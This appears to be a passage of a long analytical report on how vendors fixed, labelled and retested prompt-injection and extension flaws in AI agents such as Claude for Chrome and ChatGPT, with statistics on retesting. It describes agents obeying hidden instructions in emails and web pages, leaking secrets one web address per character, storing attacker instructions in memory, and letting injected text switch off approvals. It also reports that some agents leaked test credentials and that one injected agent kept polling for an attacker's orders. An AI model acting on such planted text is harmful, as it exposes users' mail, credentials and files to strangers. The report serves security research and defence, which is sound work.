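
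In its first report, Manifold said other extensions could still start the tasks. As Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) puts it, the fixed list "changed what could be asked, but not who could ask it". Each task began when the user clicked a button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude's extension didn't check, so a script could press the button. In the default mode, Claude then read nothing until the user clicked an approval box, and Manifold scored the flaw at 7.7 out of 10. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran at once, and Manifold scored the flaw at 9.6.

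The second report concerned a setting in the side panel's address that started the panel with every permission check switched off. A red warning appeared only after the session had started. Outside code could not reach this setting directly, so it would matter only in combination with another flaw. The setting may be left over from the separate panel that LayerX had described in 1.0.70, with outside access since blocked, but this is a guess based on the two descriptions.

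Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and later closed them. It closed the one about the setting as "informative" because, it said, only the extension uses the setting, for tasks the user has already told Claude to run unattended. That decision seems defensible, since nobody had a way to exploit the setting from outside.

The other closure is harder to defend. In May Anthropic accepted that its fix was incomplete, saying that the underlying problem was already covered by the earlier ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". Before 9 June it marked the internal report meant to cover the complete fix as resolved. On 7 July Manifold compared version 1.0.80 with 1.0.72 and found that the code behind both flaws was identical to the byte, although Anthropic had put out eight releases in between.

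Most of these labels make sense individually. A company may well want to track a cause in one report and close the others that point to it. But this works only if that report stays open until the cause is gone. Anthropic closed it too, leaving no open report that outsiders knew of, although Manifold's evidence indicated that the flaw was still there.

HackerOne defines "resolved" as meaning that the attack no longer reproduces, which does not fit Manifold's findings. The Hacker News points out that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a fix was still coming or Anthropic had decided that the remaining risk did not justify one. There is a reasonable case for deciding against a fix. The attack needs a hostile extension in the user's browser, which is already a serious problem, and in the default mode the user still had to approve the task. A busy security team could give the flaw fairly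 low priority for those reasons.

However, Chrome can limit an extension to particular sites, and one limited to claude.ai can't access Gmail directly but could gain some access through Claude. Manifold also says that a single line of code would make Claude for Chrome reject scripted clicks, so the effort required is a poor excuse. I suspect that line would be only a partial fix.

An extension that can redraw the page could presumably place the same button under something the user means to click, so the click would be genuine.

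If Anthropic had decided to accept the risk, "informative" would have been the more accurate label, and a public note advising users to keep approvals on would have taken little effort. Anthropic also had an interest in a clean security record because it was preparing the extension for general release. Nothing public shows that this influenced the label.

The labels confused at least one publication. Malwarebytes told its readers that Anthropic had closed both of Manifold's reports "as resolved". The Hacker News and TechRadar say that Anthropic closed one because another report covered it and marked the other as informational. Malwarebytes added that researchers considered the fix incomplete, but a customer who heard only that the reports were resolved would have assumed Anthropic had repaired the extension.

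### Journalists read the code

The Hacker News checked the extension's code itself rather than rely on Manifold's word or Anthropic's label. Its journalists downloaded version 1.0.80 from the Chrome Web Store, unpacked it and went through all 90 of its JavaScript bundles, the files that hold the program's code. They found that the button still accepted any matching click without checking whether a person had made it, and that the side panel still switched off its permission checks when its address contained the setting.

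The journalists could do this because Chrome has to download an extension's code to run it. The code is usually compressed and unpleasant to read, but anyone can unpack the file and search it. They needed no help from Anthropic or Manifold, and another newsroom with the same file would find the same lines. The Hacker News had an interest of its own, since alarming stories bring a security news site readers, but that hardly matters when anyone can check the evidence.

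The inspection established what was in version 1.0.80, but the claim that nothing had changed since May rests on Manifold's comparison with the older version. A missing check also doesn't prove that an attack succeeds, because the model might still refuse the task. Readers have to rely on Manifold's own tests for that, in which a short script triggered the task whether the panel was using Opus, Sonnet or Fable, three of Anthropic's models. Reading the code could not show whether Anthropic was right to leave it unchanged.

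So the journalists in effect settled whether Anthropic had changed the code that Manifold complained about, but Anthropic still decided what users would run. As of 14 July, The Hacker News had found no patch, CVE record, advisory or public response to Manifold. Its readers learned that they should turn off "Act without asking" and review their other extensions, but Anthropic had given its other customers no public reason to do either.

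### BioShocking: one finding, six vendors

In June LayerX published an attack that affected six products, which allows a rough comparison of how vendors respond. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) covered it on 24 June. LayerX called the attack BioShocking, after a video game whose hero is brainwashed. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, so an agent asked to win the game learned that the usual rules did not apply. The last step sent the agent to the user's GitHub repository and had it copy login details for the attacker. All six agents did so, though the details were test data.

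The six were OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's extension, and three smaller browsers, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. LayerX sent its report to Perplexity on 20 October 2025, to OpenAI and the three smaller vendors on 30 October, and to Anthropic on 26 January 2026. LayerX lists OpenAI's response as "Fixed", Perplexity's as "Closed / ignored" and Anthropic's as "Patch failed". The other three did not respond.

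The six entries are LayerX's own account, and they are too thin to rank the vendors. Anthropic is one of only two vendors that LayerX credits with attempting a fix, though its label, "Patch failed", sounds worse than "No response". "Closed / ignored" could mean that a vendor read the report and rejected it or that it never looked at it. LayerX gives no date for any retest and no number of attempts, so "Fixed" may mean only that Atlas now recognises this particular puzzle, and "Patch failed" may rest on one successful attack or on fifty.

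Unpacking Anthropic's extension would not have shown whether this flaw was fixed, because the weakness lies in how a language model interprets its situation, and the model runs on the vendor's servers. Outsiders could at least check for LayerX's first recommendation, a confirmation request before an agent reads anything from a logged-in account. Each vendor decided for itself what to do with the report. People using the three browsers whose makers never replied could learn of the attack only when LayerX published it, almost eight months after reporting it.

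### After general release

When Anthropic began testing the extension with 1,000 users in August 2025, it wrote that "some vulnerabilities remain to be fixed" before a general release. It released the extension to every paid plan on 26 August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* credits better defences against prompt injection for the release and reports attack success rates at or close to zero. Those rates cover instructions hidden in web content, not another extension posing as the user. The announcement does not mention the reports from LayerX or Manifold.

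The release also changed the approval box, the safeguard that had mattered most in July, when it stood between a forged click and the user's email. Claude now approves actions by default if it judges them safe, and users who want to approve each one have to change a setting. An automated check compares each action with what the user originally asked for and blocks it if the two don't match.

This should work well against an instruction hidden in an email, because the hidden instruction will usually differ from the user's request. It is less clear that it would work against a forged click, because the request itself is then fake and asks the agent to read the user's email.

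That is an inference from Anthropic's description, and nobody appears to have tested it publicly. Anthropic may have repaired the button since July. The side panel has changed, and on several plans it now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* advises people to keep sensitive accounts in a separate browser profile, but it does not warn them about other extensions. Nobody appears to have published an inspection of any version after 1.0.80, and Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to LayerX or Manifold. Someone with the current version could test whether the button now checks for a real click.

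The closest thing to later evidence comes from Forever Security, which sells protection for employees' computers. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026), published on 16 September, describes how the company used a single extension to take control of AI agents in four products, including Claude in Chrome, by taking over the web page that each agent trusted. Anthropic paid a $600 bounty, which suggests it accepted the report. The Claude finding has no CVE record and rests on Forever Security's account. It was published three weeks after the general release, but this does not show that the attack worked on the released version.

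Forever Security's other finding concerned Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude on a desktop computer. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman showed that an extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to make Claude install software on the computer. Approval requests did not prevent this, because they appeared on the web page, where the extension could click "Allow" itself.

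The company reported this on 14 May. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the researchers say Anthropic accepted the flaw as valid five days later but closed the report as a duplicate of something it had found internally. On 13 October Anthropic told them it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month. On 4 November Weizman wrote that the flaw could still be exploited. Anthropic's help page, updated a few days earlier, said existing Dispatch users on some plans "can keep using it for now".

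Retiring Dispatch would remove this route completely, and any user of the feature could see whether Anthropic had done it. Weizman argues that two other Claude features allow the same attack, but he reports no test of either.

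## ChatGPT's connectors: a fix that outsiders cannot inspect

The Hacker News could check Anthropic's extension because Chrome had downloaded its code to the journalists' computers. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, and so do the tools it uses to read a customer's email and open web pages. In 2025 Radware, a network and application security vendor, reported two ways to steal data through those tools. OpenAI says little about how it fixed either, so outsiders have had to infer the changes from ChatGPT's behavior.

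### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Connectors link ChatGPT to outside accounts such as Gmail, Google Drive or Slack. Deep Research, which can use them, is an agent that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an email that looked like a routine note about a company restructuring but contained hidden instructions. They told the agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox, add them to the end of a web address and open it. A website's owner can see every address that visitors request, so opening the page sent the data to the attacker. The user only had to ask for research on the day's emails.

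Radware reported this through Bugcrowd on 18 June 2025. The next day, Bugcrowd passed the report to OpenAI, and Radware added a more reliable version of the attack. The next entry in Radware's timeline, for early August, reads "The vulnerability is fixed. No communication to us." On 3 September, 77 days after the report, OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and marked it resolved. Radware (2025) commended OpenAI's collaboration in a press release on 18 September, despite the silence in August. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that OpenAI said by early August that the flaw was fixed. If so, it apparently did not tell Radware.

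Radware reported the bypass, ZombieAgent, on 26 September. Bugcrowd asked for more details within two hours and got them the next day. On 29 September Radware sent a stronger version that it said worked every time, and on 30 September Bugcrowd reproduced the attack and forwarded it to OpenAI. Four weeks later, after Radware asked for an update, Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report, and Radware published on 8 January 2026. Bugcrowd had independently confirmed the attack, but nobody has published a retest of the December fix.

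OpenAI has said little publicly. A spokesperson confirmed to The Record that the first report came through the bounty programme, and added that the company continually improves its safeguards. In March 2026 OpenAI reprinted part of an attack email from outside researchers. The email's wording matches the ShadowLeak email, and OpenAI said the attack worked 50% of the time. Radware claims 100% for its final method. Neither company gives a number of attempts, and Radware had several working emails, so both figures may be correct. OpenAI's post doesn't mention the bypass.

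Radware sells a product for protecting agents. In its ShadowLeak post, it invites readers to try the product and recommends continuous monitoring of agents' behaviour. In September a Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company had not seen anyone exploit ShadowLeak. The following January, Radware (2026) said that attackers "are already exploiting" companies' inability to see what agents do, but described no incident.

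### Why one character at a time is enough

According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI had responded to earlier attacks by stopping ChatGPT from changing web addresses. ChatGPT could open an address exactly as it appeared in an email but would not add anything to it. This blocked the ShadowLeak method, which needed the agent to add the stolen name to an address.

Radware's new email supplied a complete web address for each letter and digit, and one for the space, so ChatGPT did not have to alter any. It spelled out the secret by opening the matching addresses in order. None of them contained private data, but the attacker could read the secret from the sequence ChatGPT opened.

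If the attacker supplies N addresses, each request carries up to log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Radware's 37 characters give about 5.2 bits per request. A secret with M equally likely values takes log M ÷ log N requests, rounded up. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, so it takes twenty requests with two addresses, six with ten, and two with a thousand. Cutting the number of addresses slows the leak, but it stops only when the private data can't affect which addresses the agent opens, or whether it opens any.

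Slowing the leak still has some value. Leaking a 2,000-character contract one character at a time would take 2,000 requests, and the agent could refuse or make a mistake on any of them. If each request succeeds 99% of the time, a 16-digit card number arrives complete about 85% of the time, while the contract almost never does. So the restriction probably protected long documents well, but it did little for passwords, login codes and card numbers, which are short and valuable.

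The trick wasn't new, either. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the researcher Johann Rehberger recalls that in 2023 he described using one address per letter. OpenAI could have known of this objection to its rule before Radware demonstrated it.

The December fix went further. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (Goodin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT would no longer open a link from an email unless the link appeared in a public index or the user had supplied it. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), a crawler with no access to anyone's conversations records addresses on the public web, and ChatGPT opens only those automatically. For any other address, the Safe Url check warns the user or blocks the request. OpenAI decided against a list of trusted websites because such sites can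 redirect visitors elsewhere, and because frequent warnings train people to click through them.

This rule is much better because an attacker can no longer invent 37 addresses, but ChatGPT can still choose among public ones. Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that a larger website probably has enough indexed pages for the whole alphabet, and that an attacker could assign meanings to thousands of them. With 4,096 pages, each request could carry 12 bits, more than twice as much as in Radware's version. Rehberger says OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the one-address-per-letter problem.

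Rehberger suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. That would make the attack harder, but the agent could still send one bit per page by opening some pages and skipping others. In principle, 37 pages could carry 37 bits even if the requests arrived out of order, and a nine-digit passport number needs only 30. It is unclear whether an attacker could get today's ChatGPT to do this reliably, and Rehberger had not recently tested it. OpenAI calls the rule one layer of defence and describes the work as "not a one-time fix".

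### Whether the first fix was false

The August fix was narrower than many readers would have assumed, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI described it falsely. OpenAI marked one report as resolved, and Radware accepts that the emails in that report no longer worked after the fix. OpenAI does not appear to have promised that email data could no longer leave through a web address.

OpenAI also didn't say what it had changed. Customers who read in September that ShadowLeak had been fixed could reasonably have thought it was safe to connect an inbox, but they remained exposed to the bypass for almost three more months. If OpenAI had said that ChatGPT could no longer add text to links, anyone who knew Rehberger's 2023 trick could have spotted the gap. Attackers could have spotted it too, but Radware found it without that information and reported it 23 days after OpenAI marked the first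 flaw resolved.

In this report's terms, the August change was a partial fix. ChatGPT still followed instructions in a stranger's email and could still contact the stranger's server after reading private messages. It is less certain that OpenAI made the change because of ShadowLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* presents it that way, while Radware mentions only "previous attacks". OpenAI had introduced a link check in December 2023, and Embrace The Red dates further restrictions to around August 2025, so the rule that Radware bypassed may have been part of a wider set of restrictions.

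Another of OpenAI's rules had a similar gap. ChatGPT can save facts about a user in its memory, and OpenAI had stopped it from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connector. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connector afterwards, so a hostile file could save an instruction in memory that told ChatGPT to check for the attacker's emails whenever the user wrote to it. Radware also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice. Restricting links would not prevent this, because the attack does not need to send any data out. Radware's single entry for 16 December does not make clear which of these problems OpenAI fixed.

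### Retesting a service on OpenAI's servers

Manifold could compare two versions of Anthropic's extension and show that the disputed code had not changed. Radware had no file to compare and no version number to cite for OpenAI's link rule. Like Brandt, it could see that its old email had stopped working, but it could no longer run the old system for comparison. A later retest might also run on a different model.

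An experiment in *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) shows how little a failed attack reveals about why it failed. Rahman and Kim gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developers can use directly, a fake secret and web pages that disguised a request for it, for example by calling it a "signature" that a form required. With the most effective wordings, the model leaked the secret every time. They then planted a fake secret in their own ChatGPT account and asked ChatGPT to summarise similar pages. It leaked nothing in 48 valid attempts.

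Rahman and Kim list five possible reasons. ChatGPT may have been running a different model or following stricter standing instructions. OpenAI may have cleaned the web pages first or used a separate detector for injected instructions. Or the test may have been too easy to pass, because it only counted a leak if the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply, where a filter could catch it. They sensibly don't choose among these, but they write that whatever stopped the leak was "above the base model", which doesn't follow if the model was different. Their result is also little evidence about Radware's attacks, which sent data out through web requests rather than replies.

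Outsiders can still learn a good deal without access to the source code. If a tester puts a made-up secret in an inbox and it turns up in the tester's own web server logs, the attack works, even if the vendor says it has been fixed. A failed attack is harder to interpret, but the tester can narrow down the causes by asking the agent to open a harmless page on the same server. If the page opens, OpenAI has not simply blocked the server. The tester can then change one detail at a time, such as whether the agent has to add anything to the address, and work out roughly what the rule forbids.

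Such tests can't show how OpenAI enforces the rule. Radware observed that ChatGPT refused to add text to an address even when told to. That refusal could come from a hard boundary in conventional code, like Comet's block on files, or only from the model's training. Source code would show which. It would also help show whether the rule covered every part of the product. This is a concern because Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI had left its earlier link check out of the Mac and iPhone apps. Without the code, an outsider has to try each app separately and may not know about all of them.

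Customers would find it even harder to learn whether anyone used the attack before the fix. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so they never passed through the customer's own security systems, as Radware notes. OpenAI's logs might show them, but the company does not appear to have said whether it searched. Radware lists no CVE record for either flaw, so customers could not look them up in that catalogue. Outsiders without the privileged access that some government testers get have to rely on what OpenAI tells them about these points.

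### AgentForger: a repair that nobody disputed

In June 2026 OpenAI fixed another serious flaw in ChatGPT within four days, and Zenity, which had found it, was satisfied. The flaw was in Workspace Agents, a feature that lets employees build an agent by describing what they want. Zenity Labs found that a link to the building page could include instructions that ChatGPT carried out as soon as a logged-in employee opened it. One click could create an agent with access to the employee's connected email and files, turn off its approval requests and set it to check for an attacker's orders every five minutes. Zenity called this AgentForger.

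Zenity reported the vulnerability through Bugcrowd on 4 June. Bugcrowd triaged the report the next day, and OpenAI accepted it. On 8 June OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), a press release dated 23 July, praised OpenAI's speed. Zenity had protection to sell, as it did with Comet. It used the release to argue that existing security tools could not detect this kind of attack, but it did not question the fix.

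This was easy to settle because the main question was whether the page would run instructions from a link without asking. A tester could put a harmless instruction in the link, open it and see whether ChatGPT started work. If the page ignored that part of the link, no wording could help an attacker. The flaw was also of a familiar type, which web developers call cross-site request forgery, and they agree that a stranger's link should not trigger actions in a user's name. OpenAI could remove the feature without inconveniencing users much, whereas Deep Research would be of little use if it couldn't open web pages.

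OpenAI's servers were as closed to outsiders in June 2026 as they had been the year before, but this time a tester could see the relevant behaviour. The four days therefore don't prove that OpenAI had become better at handling reports since ShadowLeak, though it may have. Deleting one feature of a link is also a much smaller job than controlling every web address an agent might open.

The lack of a dispute doesn't prove that the fix was complete, either. Zenity Labs identified a second cause: written instructions could switch off the approvals meant to restrain the agent. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes both causes but says only that OpenAI removed the link feature. If instructions can still turn off approvals, another way of getting hostile text into the builder could bring the danger back. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*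 likewise relies on Zenity's account and includes no comment from OpenAI. Zenity's timeline lists no retest.

Removing the feature also would not, by itself, delete an agent that an attacker had already created. That agent could keep checking for orders every five minutes even if the employee never opened ChatGPT again. OpenAI could search its records for agents built from these links, but neither company has said publicly whether OpenAI did so.

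## How much testing shows that a fix works

In the invented case, Brandt sent Tarn's agent the old email ten times after the fix, and nothing happened. Ten clean retests may not be enough. If the email still had a 20% chance of working each time, all ten attempts would fail about 11% of the time, and Brandt would wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

### Counting clean retests

If an attack still succeeds with probability p on each attempt after a fix, n independent attempts will all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 20%, a tester who stops after five retests will pass the broken fix about 33% of the time (0.8^5). Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 14 retests. For the attack on ChatGPT that worked half the time in OpenAI's tests, five would be enough.

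A tester doesn't know p but can calculate how large it could still be after n clean retests. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 attempts, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After Brandt's ten clean attempts, the success rate could still be up to 26%. After Rahman and Kim's 48 failed attempts against ChatGPT, it could be up to about 6%. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success.

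Even an attack with a very low success rate is likely to work if the attacker can try it enough times. If an attack works 0.3% of the time and the attacker can try 10,000 times, the attacker should expect about 30 successes. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.997^10,000, or roughly one in ten trillion, and the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 231st attempt. To keep the chance of any success in 10,000 attempts below 5%, the vendor would need to reduce the success rate to about one in 200,000. A tester would need nearly 600,000 attempts without a success to demonstrate that rate. Few testers could run that many for every vulnerability report, which is a good argument for limits in conventional code that don't depend on odds.

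All these figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attacks often break that assumption. Suppose a vendor runs 1,000 different attacks once each and three succeed. The vendor would report a 0.3% success rate whether every attack has a 0.3% chance of working or three always work and the other 997 never do. In the second case, an attacker who repeated one attack 10,000 times would succeed every time or not at all. An attacker who tried all 1,000 in random order would find a working one after about 250 attempts on average, and could then use it on every user.

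The US standards agency NIST advises evaluators to try each attack more than once. According to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, repeating the attacks in NIST's agent-hijacking tests raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 82% of the time. Repetition helped less than that, presumably because some attacks nearly always worked and others hardly ever did. A vendor can also make later attempts less likely to succeed, for instance by blocking a sender after the first hundred suspicious emails.

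### Attackers who rewrite the attack

The formula applies only to the email that Brandt re-sent, but an attacker whose email fails will write a different one. Brave's last tests before publishing also appeared to show that Comet was fixed, but Brave later found that it was still vulnerable.

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence it faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this knowledge makes. The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and two to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

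Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add wording to the prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate models meant to detect hostile text. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same action.

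Every attack repeated the same steps of proposing some text, scoring how close it came to working, and revising the best candidates. In most tests, a program did this. Some programs used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model learns from its scores. Others had a language model rewrite the best attempts so far, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

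Attack success rates against most of the defences were originally reported as near zero, but most of the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Against PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, it rose from 0% to 71% when PIGuard was protecting an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the scenarios where the program beat that combination, it needed a median of 46 attempts, so a tester who stopped after 20 would have missed most of the successes.

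Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked, and when several people tried. The defence MELON let through 76% of a program's attacks when the program knew nothing about it, and 95% once the program had a description of how it worked. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in each. The most successful person who tried all of them succeeded in 75%.

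Some defences may still help despite these results. The program could see the filters' confidence scores, which criminals usually can't. Spotlighting with GPT-5 Mini limited the program's success rate to 47%. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that set the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because attacks on those designs were guaranteed to fail in most of the study's scenarios.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences, including one such design, CaMeL, and gave the attacker less help. Their program learned only whether an attack had worked and had six rounds of revision. It still raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28% on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Defences that restrict what the agent can do held up much better. Three of them, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the rate at or below 11% for every type of task, although ROPE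 is partly the researchers' own work.

The protection often made the agent less useful. With DRIFT, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6% of ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it, down from 70.2% without it. An agent that refuses to do anything would pass every security test, so a retest has to include ordinary work. The choice of task also affects the results. PIGuard let through 17% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini when the user had specified everything, but 54% when the user left the action itself to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

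Newer models are harder to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By autumn 2026, attacks reused from the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

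That figure comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which then showed how little it proves. The Google DeepMind team had 16 copies of an AI model attack together, sharing notes and their best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the planted text had to make the target use a tool unrelated to the user's request. Three weaker Gemini models each made 150 attempts per scenario against Gemini 4 Argon, and none succeeded. Each attacker therefore failed 15,000 times, which by the rule of three puts its success rate below 0.02%.

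Argon then attacked itself in 100 scenarios. It succeeded in 13 within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full 320. The bound was sound for the attackers that had produced the clean results, but badly wrong for Argon, which was a better attacker. Argon's success rate also rose faster than the formula allows. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 13% at 150 attempts would imply about 26% at 320, rather than the observed 34%. Learning from failed attempts would explain the difference, though with so few scenarios some of it could be luck.

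One of the weaker models failed in all 100 scenarios at first, but succeeded in eight when it could read Argon's reasoning. Outside finders normally don't have that access. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off Google's separate defences, and many of the planted actions were harmless, so the figures apply to the model and not to a finished Google product.

An attack program can also fail because it is poorly suited to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, describes an adaptive attack that never got the feedback it needed to improve. The paper leaves the run out of its results because a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A vendor whose own testers found nothing should be equally careful about treating that as evidence that a fix works.

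### What Anthropic's published rates support

The success rates Anthropic has published for its Chrome agent over the course of a year show how much such rates depend on the test. The first set, in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, came from the company's own testing, in which the agent acted without approval.

| Published | Attacks | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios | Not stated | 23.6% before new safeguards, 11.2% after |
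| August 2025 | Four browser-specific types, such as hidden form fields | Not stated | 35.7% before new safeguards, 0% after |
| November 2025 | Anthropic's automated attacker, combining known techniques | 100 per environment | 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards |
| August 2026 | The test developed for the pilot, now retired | Not stated | 0% for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 without extra safeguards |
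| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Not stated | Opus 5: 3.8% without extra safeguards, 0% with them; Fable 5: 0.3% with them |

Willison (2025), a software developer, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". The November figure is much lower, but it is a share of all attacks on the model, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. If those attempts were independent, a 1.4% rate would mean at least one success in about three-quarters of the environments. The true share may be much lower, because the successes may have come from a few easy environments. Anthropic gives sample sizes of about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts but not the number of environments in which the attacker eventually succeeded, which a customer would most want to know.

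Anthropic published the best evidence of how much the choice of test matters. With the strongest safeguards of November 2025, Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 1.4% on the old test. When Anthropic ran the same model with safeguards from that period on the new test, the rate was 16.7%. Most of the difference probably comes from the new test's stronger attacks, though some may come from changes in the model's settings and in how Anthropic graded the results. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the higher rate, since it made the earlier result look worse.

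The zeros from August 2026 should be read with the same care. Anthropic does not state in the text how many attacks it ran. Fable 5's 0.3% implies at least one success, so, allowing for rounding, at least 286 attacks must have reached that model. If Opus 5 faced only that many, its zero is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and the difference between the two models could easily be luck. If it faced more, the highest rate compatible with its zero would be lower. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged them all low severity.

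Anthropic also doesn't explain whether the professional testers could revise their attacks after seeing how the new safeguards responded. If they couldn't, the zero applies only to a fixed set of attacks, like the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned. An Anthropic help page gives an attack success rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, but it also describes a test that "combines known effective attack techniques". Supporting a figure that low takes about 3,700 attempts with no successful attack, and even then the figure would apply only to known techniques.

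A report of zero successful attacks shows only that the attacks tried did not work on that version in that number of attempts. The result is useful for comparing one release with the next on the same test, but it doesn't show a customer that a particular finder's bypass has stopped working unless that bypass was among the attacks.

### Patches that pass the test and leave the flaw

Ordinary code can also pass a retest while still containing the flaw. For *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the password-manager company 1Password had two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, repair six vulnerabilities in open-source software, including Linux and Chrome. Each needed changes in several places, and all had been disclosed recently enough that the models had probably not seen the real fixes in training. The researchers sometimes gave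 the models wrong information about the cause. Of the 6,480 patches generated, they excluded 400 in which a model seemed to have looked up the answer.

Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw without changing how the program behaved or weakening its security elsewhere. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed something unrelated, for instance by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. Accurate guidance raised the share of fixes without side effects only to 31%, and wrong guidance cut it to 15%.

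More than a third of the patches that counted as fixing the flaw were fragile: they blocked a route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. For example, one of the six flaws let an attacker's text reach a component that would run it as commands. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, when a sound fix would have replaced the component with a restricted one. According to 1Password, 17% of patches fixed the underlying flaw robustly.

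The exact percentages are uncertain because AI models also did the grading. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique, quotes the study's finding that the automated grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. The critique also reports that 248 patches for the Linux flaw reintroduced a known bug, and that the graders caught 24 of them. Linux's maintainers made the same mistake in their first fix, so it isn't unique to AI. The study has no comparison group of human programmers.

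Other limits may have made the models look worse than they are. 1Password acknowledges feedback that its restrictions may have held them back, and CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study did not include newer models with stronger security skills. The finding about fragile patches will probably hold up better than the percentages. Team Atlanta reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand for *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* and needed a separate category for those that passed every automated check without correctly fixing the flaw.

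### The parts of a fair test

For a fair test, Tarn would keep one version of its agent available, with the model, filters, instructions and settings unchanged, so that both sides were examining the same thing until the test was over. It would also keep the vulnerable version from March. The tester could then run the original attack on both. If the attack failed even on the March version, something would be wrong with the test, and its failure on the new version would be little evidence that the fix worked.

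Tarn and Brandt would next agree on the attacker's budget: how many attempts, how much time, which attacking model or how many people, and what they could see. Attackers beat Gemini 4 Argon in 13 scenarios or 34, depending on the number of attempts, so a result without a budget is almost meaningless. The budget should grow with the possible harm, so an agent that can send passport scans to strangers should be attacked for longer than one that sorts newsletters. The tester should also know how the fix works, since real attackers may eventually work it out, and ideally be able to read the agent's reasoning, which makes weaknesses easier to find.

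The attacks should include variants written after Tarn has frozen the build and kept from Tarn until the test is over, so that Tarn can't train the agent to recognise them. The variants also have to differ in more than wording. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which one attack program produced 7,132 working attacks and another produced 4,282. The researchers retrained copies of a small model on each collection and then tried new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed 19 tasks and the other failed 11. The researchers think this is partly because such programs find a trick that works and keep rewording it. By the same reasoning, 300 rewordings of Brandt's accounts-department email would be much closer to one test than to 300.

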